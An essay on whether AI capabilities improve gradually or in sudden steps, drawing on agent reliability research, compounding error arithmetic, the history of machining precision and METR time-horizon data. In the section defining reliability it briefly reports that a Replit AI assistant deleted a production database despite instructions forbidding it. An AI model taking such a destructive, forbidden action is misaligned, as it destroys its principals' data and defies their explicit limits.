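# Whether new AI capabilities arrive gradually or as a sudden step

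## The question and the three things that can jump

AI models have gained new abilities every year since the early 2020s, but the people who build, use and study them disagree about how those abilities arrive. Some think a new ability is the sum of many small improvements, much as gradual refinement made machine tools precise enough to build new kinds of machine. Others think the important abilities arrive suddenly, when somebody has a new idea or the models pass a threshold. The answer affects how well we can forecast progress. If abilities accumulate, past trends are a fair guide to what comes next, and many of today's failures should fade as the systems make fewer mistakes. If abilities need new ideas, trends can continue for years without producing them, and forecasts based on those trends can miss a sudden jump.

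Programming at the end of 2025 is one example. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and led self-driving at Tesla, was sceptical of AI systems that write software on their own. By February 2026 he thought that such systems "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes how he used one to build a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the task in plain English, and the system worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. He said the same job would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

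Karpathy presented this as a break with gradual progress. Willison, looking at the same few weeks, wrote that the models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they can handle many harder coding problems. On that reading, the models got a little better at each step of the work from one version to the next, and the job as a whole went from not worth attempting to done in half an hour. Nobody measured the steps in Karpathy's dashboard, so "incrementally" is Willison's impression. The two descriptions are compatible because Karpathy's is about the whole job and Willison's is about the models.

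### The terms

The systems in this case are agents, AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. The underlying model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to continue text from huge amounts of it and is then trained further to act as an assistant. To build a dashboard, the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again, perhaps hundreds of times.

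The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and retries. A better harness can produce what looks like a better model. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the turning point in programming to November 2025 and credits Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". The contributions of model and harness are harder to separate in another release from that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's training prepared it for "compaction". When a session nears the limit of the text the model can hold at once, the Codex software condenses the history so that the model has room to continue. Tasks that used to fail at that limit could now finish. Part of that gain comes from the model's training and part from the software, but users see only that long tasks have begun to work.

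Reliability means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds at what it is able to do, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and split it into four parts:

- consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again;
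- robustness: whether it copes when a tool fails or somebody rephrases the request;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how bad the consequences are when it does go wrong.

They treat all four as separate from raw ability. If two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same recognisable fifth and the other fails at random, only the first is easy to work with. A success rate also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also requires that people can recover from the agent's failures and govern the agent.

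Brittleness is the tendency to fail badly when inputs or circumstances differ slightly from familiar ones. An agent is brittle if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or if it breaks when a database returns its columns in a different order.

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours; its horizon at 80% is shorter. A step change is a jump between successive systems much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Companies use the phrase more loosely. Anthropic called its Mythos model a "step change" when announcing it in April 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The stricter definition can be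 checked against data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. On that score, the early version of Mythos was around seven months ahead of trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Whether seven months counts as "much larger" is open to argument.

### Error rate, task success and use

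Much of the dispute over gradual and sudden progress comes from running together three quantities.

The per-step error rate is the chance that one step goes wrong in a way that ruins the task unless something corrects it. Task success is the chance that the agent completes the whole task correctly. Use is what people give the agent to do, and how far they let it work without checking.

Take an agent that processes a firm's monthly expense claims, and suppose that the job has a hundred steps and that any uncorrected slip spoils the result. Last year's version got 98% of its steps right, which sounds good, but a typical run then contained a couple of errors and only about one run in eight came out clean. This year's version gets 99.8% right, and about four runs in five come out clean. Accuracy on single steps rose by less than two percentage points while the job went from usually failing to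 usually succeeding. (The arithmetic assumes that slips are independent of each other and that the agent never catches its own, and neither holds exactly for real agents.)

Whether that improvement looks small depends partly on what you count. The share of correct steps rises only a tiny amount, but errors fall to a tenth of what they were, which engineers call adding a "nine", as in going from 90% to 99%. A plot of accuracy will therefore look quite different from a plot of errors for the same two versions.

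Use can jump even when task success rises along a curve, steep in places, because use depends on someone's decision. The firm's accountant can't tell in advance which runs will be bad, so she checks them all, and checking a claim properly takes nearly as long as processing it. The agent therefore saves her little time as it improves from 80% to 90% to 95% clean runs. At some point, maybe 99%, she decides that the remaining errors cost less than her time and stops checking. That day the agent takes over most of the job, though it is hardly better than it was a month earlier.

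Use of a system can also stay flat long after the system has begun to succeed. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014. He still considered self-driving nowhere near done, and said that few cars were on the road and that they relied on more remote human help than passengers suppose. One perfect drive is very little evidence of the failure rate over a million drives. When a failure can injure somebody, whether the system goes into service depends on that rate.

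### Two answers

One view, which could be called the accumulation view, is that AI capabilities build up the way hardware improvements do, and that today's limits are mostly a matter of error rates that will keep falling. Karpathy made the first claim in the same interview, where he said he expected better data, chips, software for running the chips and algorithms, but no giant change of paradigm: "nothing dominates. Everything plus 20%." *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports the second claim, arguing that beyond a certain level of accuracy on single steps, small further gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If that is right, a developer could see disappointing progress on short tests while the agent was quickly becoming more useful on long jobs.

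Believing in accumulation doesn't require believing that progress will be fast. Karpathy describes a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes as much work as the last, and he reckons that he got through two or three of them in five years at Tesla. Manufacturing has a similar tradition in Six Sigma, a quality standard that pushes defects down to extremely low levels. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1*, on John D. Cook's blog, cites Six Sigma in arguing that agents can do amazing things but that no procedure yet guarantees the reliability engineers in high-stakes fields would require. The comparison with precision engineering therefore suggests a way to make agents reliable, but it may take a long time.

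The breakthrough view is that the most important capabilities need a new idea or lie beyond a threshold, so extrapolating from small gains is misleading. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for instance, found a company and build it into a large business with no human help. His main argument is that the human cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated many times, its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet this design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a comparatively simple and much more powerful learning method that nobody has found, and that LLM developers are making up for its absence with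 enormous amounts of computing and labour. Once somebody finds it, Byrnes expects that it will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from an unimpressive prototype to a superhuman system.

The standard objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that if such a profitable method existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These precedents are a bit weak, since nobody was spending billions a year to improve suitcases. The brain is a better argument, but it shows only that another learning algorithm is possible. The claim that the algorithm would arrive as a jump depends on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which Byrnes offers as a guess.

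Other critics of LLMs share the diagnosis without necessarily expecting the jump. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander names two of the best known: Yann LeCun, who thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) but not LLMs, and Gary Marcus, who expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, cites a second-hand figure that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. Doubting that scaling is enough doesn't amount to predicting a sudden step, since a new design can start out worse than the old one and overtake it slowly.

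Alexander would extrapolate from the progress of LLMs even if AGI needs a new paradigm. He expects laboratories to turn to a new approach when the old one stops producing gains. Since they already have the computing power to scale it up, he thinks progress will probably continue from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate. He and Byrnes can agree that a new idea is necessary and still disagree about whether progress will jump. Byrnes thinks the new method would need so little computing and labour that it would leap past everything before it.

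Others think models improve gradually but affect the world suddenly. Willison's "invisible capability line" is an example. Karpathy has come close to holding both ideas. In October he spoke of "everything plus 20%", but The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports him later saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. He may have changed his mind, or he may equally have been describing first how models improve and then what happened to his working day.

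### What would count as evidence

People's accounts of how useful models are do little to settle the question, because both views allow for them. The accounts also differ. Willison names GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5 as marking the turning point, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, judged that GPT-5.2 was not the step change its headline benchmarks suggested.

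Accumulation would have better support if successive models stayed close to the earlier trend on a finely graded measure, even while pass-or-fail results on particular tasks changed from failure to success. If the older model sometimes completed a task, it already had the ability and the newer model is just more reliable. If it never did, researchers can split the task into pieces and test each one. A model that can do every piece separately but never the whole task probably fails because the task is long, and making fewer errors per step should help. The accumulation view predicts that most of today's failures are of this kind.

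The breakthrough view predicts that models of the same design will keep failing at some pieces, however large they are and however often they retry, until a different design succeeds. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes such an obstacle in its slow-progress scenario, where tasks that take people more than a few hours stay hard for AI because they require higher-level strategy and taste that nobody knows how to train. A system far above trend on a graded measure would also be evidence for a jump, provided that the harness and the scoring had stayed the same. Otherwise, the effect of a new memory feature, or of a test that gives no credit for nearly finishing, can be mistaken for a breakthrough.

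## How gradual gains in precision made new machines possible

People who compare AI with precision engineering often start with James Watt's steam engine, which ran badly for years because nobody could make an accurate enough cylinder. Steam drove a piston along the cylinder, and any gap between the two let some steam escape without pushing the piston. Stewart Brand, in *Digression 1*, a history of precision that draws largely on books by Simon Winchester and David Hounshell, writes that the gap was up to half an inch on a cylinder six feet wide. A gap that wide all the way around the piston would have the same area as a hole a foot across.

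In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a new way to make cannon. Founders had been pouring iron around a clay core, which left an uneven bore. Wilkinson cast the gun solid and then cut a straight, smooth bore with a tool. A year later he ordered one of Watt's engines for his own ironworks, and when it leaked he bored its cylinder the way he bored his cannon. This reduced the gap between the piston and the cylinder to a twentieth of an inch. He later supplied hundreds of cylinders. England had about 2,000 steam engines by 1800 and 10,000 by 1850.

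Watt's engine shows that a machine can remain impractical for years until a single measurement, in this case boring accuracy, improves enough. It's a weaker example of gradual progress than people tend to assume, because accuracy improved tenfold in one step when Wilkinson applied a technique from one trade to another. The Swiss engineer Jean Maritz had already invented that technique, solid boring, for cannon in 1734. Better boring made Watt's design practical, but it couldn't have produced the design.

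### Interchangeable parts

Interchangeable parts fit the idea of slow accumulation better. In the eighteenth century gunsmiths made muskets by hand and fitted the parts of each gun to one another, so a part from one gun would not fit another without adjustment. From 1765 Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval, who ran the French artillery, tried to standardise the army's weapons. His protégé Honoré Blanc made musket locks, the firing mechanisms, to a tolerance (the allowed deviation from the specified size) of a thousandth of an inch. In 1785 Blanc took 25 locks apart in front of French officials, mixed the pieces in boxes, and built 25 working locks from pieces picked at random.

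Blanc's workshop didn't survive the French Revolution. The United States Army took up the idea after the War of 1812, in which it lost many guns that matching spare parts could have saved. At the armory in Harpers Ferry, John Hall began making rifles entirely with machine tools under an 1819 order. He checked the parts with 63 gauges, hardened steel templates that a part had to fit exactly. The workers had one set, the inspectors had another, and Hall kept a master set to settle disagreements between them.

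Winchester estimates that a gun lock needed a tolerance of about a fifth of a millimetre to work, but a fiftieth of a millimetre for its parts to be interchangeable. Hand fitting probably explains much of the difference. A gunsmith who files each piece to fit its neighbours corrects errors as he goes, whereas interchangeable parts have to fit without filing.

A fiftieth of a millimetre is also close to the thousandth of an inch that Blanc had reached with files more than thirty years before, so precision had hardly improved between the two men. Hall's advance was to reach it without a master craftsman. Most of his machine operators were boys of twelve to fifteen, and he claimed that one of them could outdo ten men with files. A lot of the history of precision consists of advances like this, which made an existing level of precision cheaper to achieve.

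That took decades. Three examiners whom Congress sent to Harpers Ferry in the 1820s reported that Hall's system was expensive to build but, once running, made rifles cheaply. The historian Merritt Roe Smith, whom Brand quotes, estimates that developing uniform standards cost more than two million dollars over forty years, and thinks only the federal government could have paid for it. Private firms copied the machines but often didn't work to the same precision. Samuel Colt had 400 specialised machine tools and falsely advertised his revolvers as interchangeable. Singer was making a million sewing machines a year by 1886, still without interchangeable parts.

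American bicycle makers achieved full interchangeability in the 1890s. Henry Ford then used interchangeable parts to build the Model T, roughly 140 years after Gribeauval started work on them. Ford also relied on a much tougher tool steel and on gauge blocks, which the Swedish machinist Carl Edvard Johansson had devised in 1896. Ford sold 16.5 million Model Ts.

Brand calculates that precision improved 50,000-fold between Watt's cylinder and Ford's factory, from a twentieth of an inch to a millionth. This overstates the gain, because the millionth of an inch is the precision of Ford's measuring blocks, while the twentieth is that of a finished cylinder as wide as a man is tall. Even on these figures, precision improved only tenfold about every 28 years.

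### How small errors limit what can be built

Precision matters more as machines get more complicated, because the errors of the parts add up. Engineers call this tolerance stacking. Take n parts that sit end to end, each of which may be too long or too short by up to t. In the worst case they all err in the same direction, and the total error is

n × t.

With 100 parts and a tolerance of 0.01 mm, that is 1 mm. If the errors are independent of one another and centred on the right size, most of them cancel. The variance of the total is then the sum of the separate variances, so its typical spread grows with the square root of the number of parts. If t marks the outer limit of what normally happens for one part, the corresponding limit for the whole row is

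√n × t,

or 0.1 mm for the same 100 parts.

The two answers differ by a factor of ten, and which one applies depends on whether the errors are independent. If a single worn tool cut all 100 parts, they may all be too long by the same amount, and the total error is again close to 1 mm. Engineers call these correlated errors.

The formulas also show how better parts make new machines possible. To build a machine with four times as many parts in the row and keep the same total error, an engineer needs parts that are twice as precise if the errors are independent, and four times as precise if they aren't. With less precise parts, the larger machine won't fit together. The writer Venkatesh Rao may have run into this problem with a toy car he built from Meccano, a metal construction kit. He followed the instructions for each of the three sections, but when he joined them, the front wheels hit the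 frame and couldn't turn. He hadn't finished diagnosing the problem, but he thought small errors in the sections were the most likely cause. Rao says the only general remedy is to make every part as precise as possible.

Computer chips follow a different rule. A machine can absorb a slightly oversized part if there is some slack elsewhere, but one speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip. Suppose that defects land on the silicon at random, independently of each other, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

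yield = exp(−A × D).

The table gives the yield, the share of chips that work, for four chip sizes, before and after the manufacturer reduces defects to a tenth of their earlier number.

| Chip area | Yield at D = 0.5 per cm² | Yield at D = 0.05 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 61% | 95% |
| 2 cm² | 37% | 90% |
| 4 cm² | 14% | 82% |
| 8 cm² | 2% | 67% |

With the same reduction in defects, a firm that sells the smallest chip would see a decent improvement in yield, while a firm that wants the largest one would go from throwing away 54 chips for every good one to throwing away one for every two good ones. Yield depends only on A × D, the chip's area times the density of defects, so a tenfold cut in defects lets a manufacturer make chips ten times as large at the same yield. The same exponential applies to an agent's work on a long task if any uncorrected slip spoils the result.

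In real factories, defects tend to cluster. Some chips have several defects while more of the others have none, so the actual yield is higher than the formula predicts from the same average density. Clustering makes the curve less steep but doesn't change its direction.

Chip makers have made transistors much smaller since the first integrated circuits of the late 1950s. Winchester told the American broadcaster PRI that the first transistors were the size of a fist and that 4.3 billion of them now fit on a chip the size of a little fingernail. He also wondered whether both mechanical and electronic precision were reaching physical limits, so the long record of steady gains may not continue.

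### How often technologies jump

People remember Wilkinson, Hall and chip manufacture because they turned out to matter, so we can't use them to estimate how common sudden progress is. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tried to establish how often technologies have advanced suddenly in the past.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and they arrived in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and classed those of more than a hundred years as large. They called a jump robust if they judged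 the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. It examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them, and at least one of more than a hundred years' in 15. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a large jump that was also robust. Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

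The 32% is best read as an upper limit, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that about a third of those, or 8% of all 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Both figures depend heavily on judgement about what to include, but both suggest that large jumps do happen and that most technologies don't have one. On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress in AI Impacts' trends.

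The results depended heavily on the choice of measure. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that came closest to measuring what a product was for. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of trend, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The telegraph cable of 1858 was an enormous jump in speed for short messages, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

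Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual gains can produce a sudden one. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. It could only fly a few hundred feet, so it had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes then got faster and flew further every year. By 1919, when one could cross the roughly 1,600 miles of open ocean, aeroplanes were far faster than ships, so the record speed for the crossing roughly quadrupled. On AI Impacts' measure of how fast a military load could cross the Atlantic, that jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

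Someone plotting the range of aeroplanes could have predicted it, but someone following only the speed of ships would have had no warning. Grace thinks the same was true of the intercontinental missile. It wasn't true of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, and the first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful. They relied on a physical process that scientists had only just discovered, and no trend in chemical explosives pointed to them.

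A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect a steeper trend afterwards, rather than the old rate resuming from a higher level.

### Whether small improvements can lead to new inventions

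A deeper objection, raised in the debate over *A bear case*, an essay which predicts that incremental scaling of LLMs won't lead to AGI, is that none of this matters because inventors don't get to new kinds of machine by improving old ones. According to this argument, small changes can add up to something entirely new only if every version along the way is possible and works. Evolution meets this condition because DNA can change one small piece at a time, and so does neural network training, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to millions of numbers. Inventors have to search among separate ideas instead, since they didn't arrive at the aeroplane by making better carriages or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT.

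Performance can rise smoothly even when designs change abruptly, if there are many separate improvements and each is small compared with the total. In one public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, programmers cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 distinct innovations, which touched nearly every part of the system. If the gains multiplied, each innovation made training about 14% faster on average, much like the pattern Karpathy described as "everything plus 20%".

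A new design can start out badly. Early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia, and the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. If people switch to a new technology roughly when it overtakes the old one, there is no reason to expect performance to jump at the switch. Defenders of this view say the same about the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Researchers had introduced its central idea, attention, three years before the first transformer, and measurements of how well models predict text show at most a change in the rate of improvement when transformers arrived.

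The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the objection is about where designs come from and the reply is about how fast performance improves. The aeroplane supports both, because shipbuilders didn't invent it and it improved gradually for sixteen years before it crossed an ocean. The reply seems more relevant to me for predicting whether AI will jump, though nuclear weapons show that it can fail. The objection has more force for predicting whether today's agents will overcome all their limits by making fewer mistakes, because some limits may come from the design itself, just as a carriage can't fly however good its wheels are.

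### Hardware and the history of neural networks

In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) told chip designers that the history of neural networks was "inextricable from hardware". The perceptron, an early neural network, stored what it had learned in the positions of motorised dials. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues published a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. It may be the earliest practical use of a network that learned all its settings by backpropagation, the training method nearly all neural networks use today.

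In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt that network to see what had changed in 33 years, and described the result in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original had taken three days to train on a workstation, while his copy trained on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The 1989 images had probably been lost, so he used a later collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to the same size. His copy roughly matched the original's accuracy, misreading 82 of 2,007 test images compared with 102.

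He then pretended to have travelled back to 1989 with everything he knew. He kept the network's size and the training images the same and changed only the methods:

- A modern way of scoring the network's errors during training left it with 87 mistakes, slightly more than before.
- A better procedure for adjusting the network brought the number down to 72.
- Shifting the training images by a pixel or so, which gives the network more variety to learn from, brought it down to 43.
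- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too much on any of them, brought it down to 32.

With only 2,007 test images, the difference between 82 and 87 errors could easily be chance, but the fall from 82 to 32 is much too large for that. Three decades of ideas had cut errors by about 60%. They also made training nearly four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant almost twelve days. When Karpathy kept the old methods but used about seven times as many training images, he got 54 errors. With both the new methods and the extra images, he got 24.

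After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that a time traveller would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer. The experiment probably makes ideas look less important than they were. Karpathy notes that many inventions of those 33 years only help much larger networks, and his had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. These inventions became useful once chips improved, and they also made it possible to use the better chips.

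Karpathy takes a similar view of the best-known leap in the field. In 2012 a network called AlexNet did so well in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, that many researchers date the modern era of AI from that result. Karpathy thinks that LeCun in 1989 would have found its design and training method extremely familiar. He says AlexNet's three inventors did the "final assembly", and he gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and cheaper, and to the people who built larger hard drives, image search and the online labour market that the contest's organisers used to clean up their labels.

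AI Impacts also looked at AlexNet and found that its error rate was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. This is weak support for Karpathy, because the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. Mythos's seven-month lead over the cybersecurity trend would fall far short of it, however much that lead mattered to the people defending networks.

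### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The quality of an agent's work depends on each step, just as the quality of a machine depends on each part. The comparison is weaker when it comes to judging whether a step was good.

A machine part's drawing gives its size and tolerance before anyone makes it, so an inspector can check the part before it goes into the machine. Ford's inspectors used a gauge with two gaps, one slightly wider than the other. A good rod passed through the wide gap but not the narrow one, so the check took no judgement. Some of an agent's steps can be checked in a similar way. A program either runs or crashes, and the claims in an expense report either add up to the stated total or don't. But an agent tidying up a customer database may have to decide whether two entries with similar names are the same person. Nobody wrote down the right answer in advance, and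 there may be nothing to check the agent's decision against. How much it helps to inspect an agent's work therefore depends a lot on the kind of work.

Rao points out that if he had put a bolt in the wrong hole, he could have found the mistake by comparing his car with the instructions. That check doesn't reveal stacked tolerances, since every bolt is in the right hole. Agents can fail in both ways. One might enter the wrong account number, which is easy to find if you look. Or it might write a market report in which each section drifts slightly from the question, until the conclusion answers a different one. Machinists deal with small errors that add up by measuring more finely. I don't know of any equivalent way to measure how far a paragraph has strayed from what the client wanted.

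The tolerance formulas also assume that an error in one part doesn't cause errors in others. If a shaft is slightly too thick, the next shaft doesn't become thicker. But an agent that misreads a deadline in step three may plan the next fifty steps around the wrong date. It may also notice the conflict in step ten and go back, a kind of correction the formulas leave out. An agent may therefore do worse or better than the formulas predict, and you can't tell which from the number of steps alone.

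Factories can also control the conditions. Ford had his gauge blocks made in a laboratory at a constant 20°C, because metal expands when it warms up. Nobody can keep conditions constant for an agent, which may have to use a website that somebody redesigned last week. An agent's low error rate under one set of conditions is some evidence of how it will perform under others, but much weaker evidence than a machinist gets from measuring a piece of steel.

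Small improvements can also be hard to detect. A machinist can measure one part and learn its error, but an agent's per-step error rate is a frequency, so estimating it takes many attempts. If a new version makes one ruinous mistake per thousand steps where the old one made two, a test of a thousand steps will often fail to show which is better. Even in ten thousand steps, you would expect only about ten mistakes from the new version and twenty from the old. Developers could be making the kind of progress that Wilkinson and Hall made and have trouble proving it.

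Chip makers have the same difficulty because they also estimate a rate by counting failures. Of the three hardware cases, theirs is the closest to an agent's long task, because one fault can ruin the whole product. But they can test each finished chip and throw away the bad ones, so a factory with a 67% yield can still sell only working chips. A client who receives 100 market reports, 33 of them wrong, can't throw away the bad ones without some way to identify them.

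## How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that writes a market report works one step at a time, but its client only cares whether the finished report is right. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of a correct report is the product of the steps' success rates. The same calculation gives the share of working chips in a factory.

Let e be the per-step error rate, the same at every step, and suppose, as in the expense-claims example, that slips are independent and that the agent never catches its own. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, and the chance of getting all n steps right is

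task success = (1 − e)ⁿ.

When e is small, 1 − e is very nearly exp(−e), so this is roughly

task success ≈ exp(−n × e).

The product n × e is the average number of ruinous mistakes in a run. The table gives this average for a task of 100 steps.

| Per-step accuracy | Average mistakes per run | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

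Turned around, the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n ≈ ln(1/s) / e,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of 50% the top of the fraction is 0.69, so an agent that errs on one step in a hundred can manage about 69 steps, and one that errs on one step in a thousand about 690. Halving e doubles the length, whichever success rate you choose. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the exact version, ln(s)/ln(1 − e), to show that task length could keep doubling at a steady pace while the gains in single-step accuracy shrink towards nothing. The effect is hard to notice in weak models. At 80% accuracy per step, an agent gets through only three steps before its chances fall to about even.

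### How sudden the change is

A task can go from usually failing to usually succeeding after a few halvings of e, the error rate per step. Each halving replaces the success rate with its square root, so a 10% success rate rises to 32%, then 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. Success rates of 10% and 90% correspond to averages of 2.30 and 0.105 mistakes per run, so going from one to the other requires e to fall 22-fold, or about 4.5 halvings.

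The number of halvings needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. The success rate on a 10,000-step task rises from 10% to 90% over the same 4.5 halvings of the per-step error rate as on a 100-step task, but later. The rise looks more sudden for the longer task when plotted against per-step accuracy, because the accuracy needed increases only from 99.977% to 99.999%, compared with 97.7% to 99.9% for the shorter task. If error rates halve at a steady pace, though, both rises take equally long.

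Nobody measures e directly on real work, so the time it takes to halve has to be inferred from time horizons, which double whenever e halves if the formula holds. Time horizon estimates usually come from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks it has timed with human experts. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, puts the trend among newer models at about four months. A task would go from 10% to 90% success in about 18 months if e halves every four months, or about 31 months if e halves every seven.

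Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% means cutting its failures tenfold, which requires halving the failure rate about 3.3 times. That would take about 13 months if the rate halves every four months, or 23 months if it halves every seven.

Compounding therefore makes success rise quickly, but not all at once. Halving the error rate adds at most 25 percentage points, when success goes from 25% to 50%. At the faster pace, that gain would have taken four months of progress. Karpathy's account of programming agents in December 2025 describes a faster change. Error rates on his kind of work may have fallen faster than the trend, or the harness and his own threshold for relying on agents may account for the rest.

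### The half-life model

METR's tasks are labeled with a human completion time rather than a number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed treating each minute of human work as a step. His model gives an agent a constant hazard rate: if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is always the same. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

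This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to finish a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

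The model makes a prediction that we can check. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

times the 50% horizon, so a little under a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the measurements. Later Claude models fit worse.

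| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | | | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

Some of these numbers are more certain than others. The Opus 4.5 values are those METR announced at the model's release, as given in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. METR's 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 50% horizon and a corrected 80% horizon of 76 minutes. The corrected figure is 9% above the uncorrected one, which must have been about 70 minutes.

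The evidence for the Mythos row is weaker. When METR added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50% figure is only a lower limit. The 80% figure comes second-hand from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If both figures are right, the ratio is below a fifth. All four measured ratios are lower than Ord predicted, and those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are less than a third of his prediction.

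### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

Some of the shortfall comes from the way METR estimates horizons. Its suite has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task several times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time humans take, and reads both horizons off the curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its slope, so METR cautions that the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates. A model that improves on very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens.

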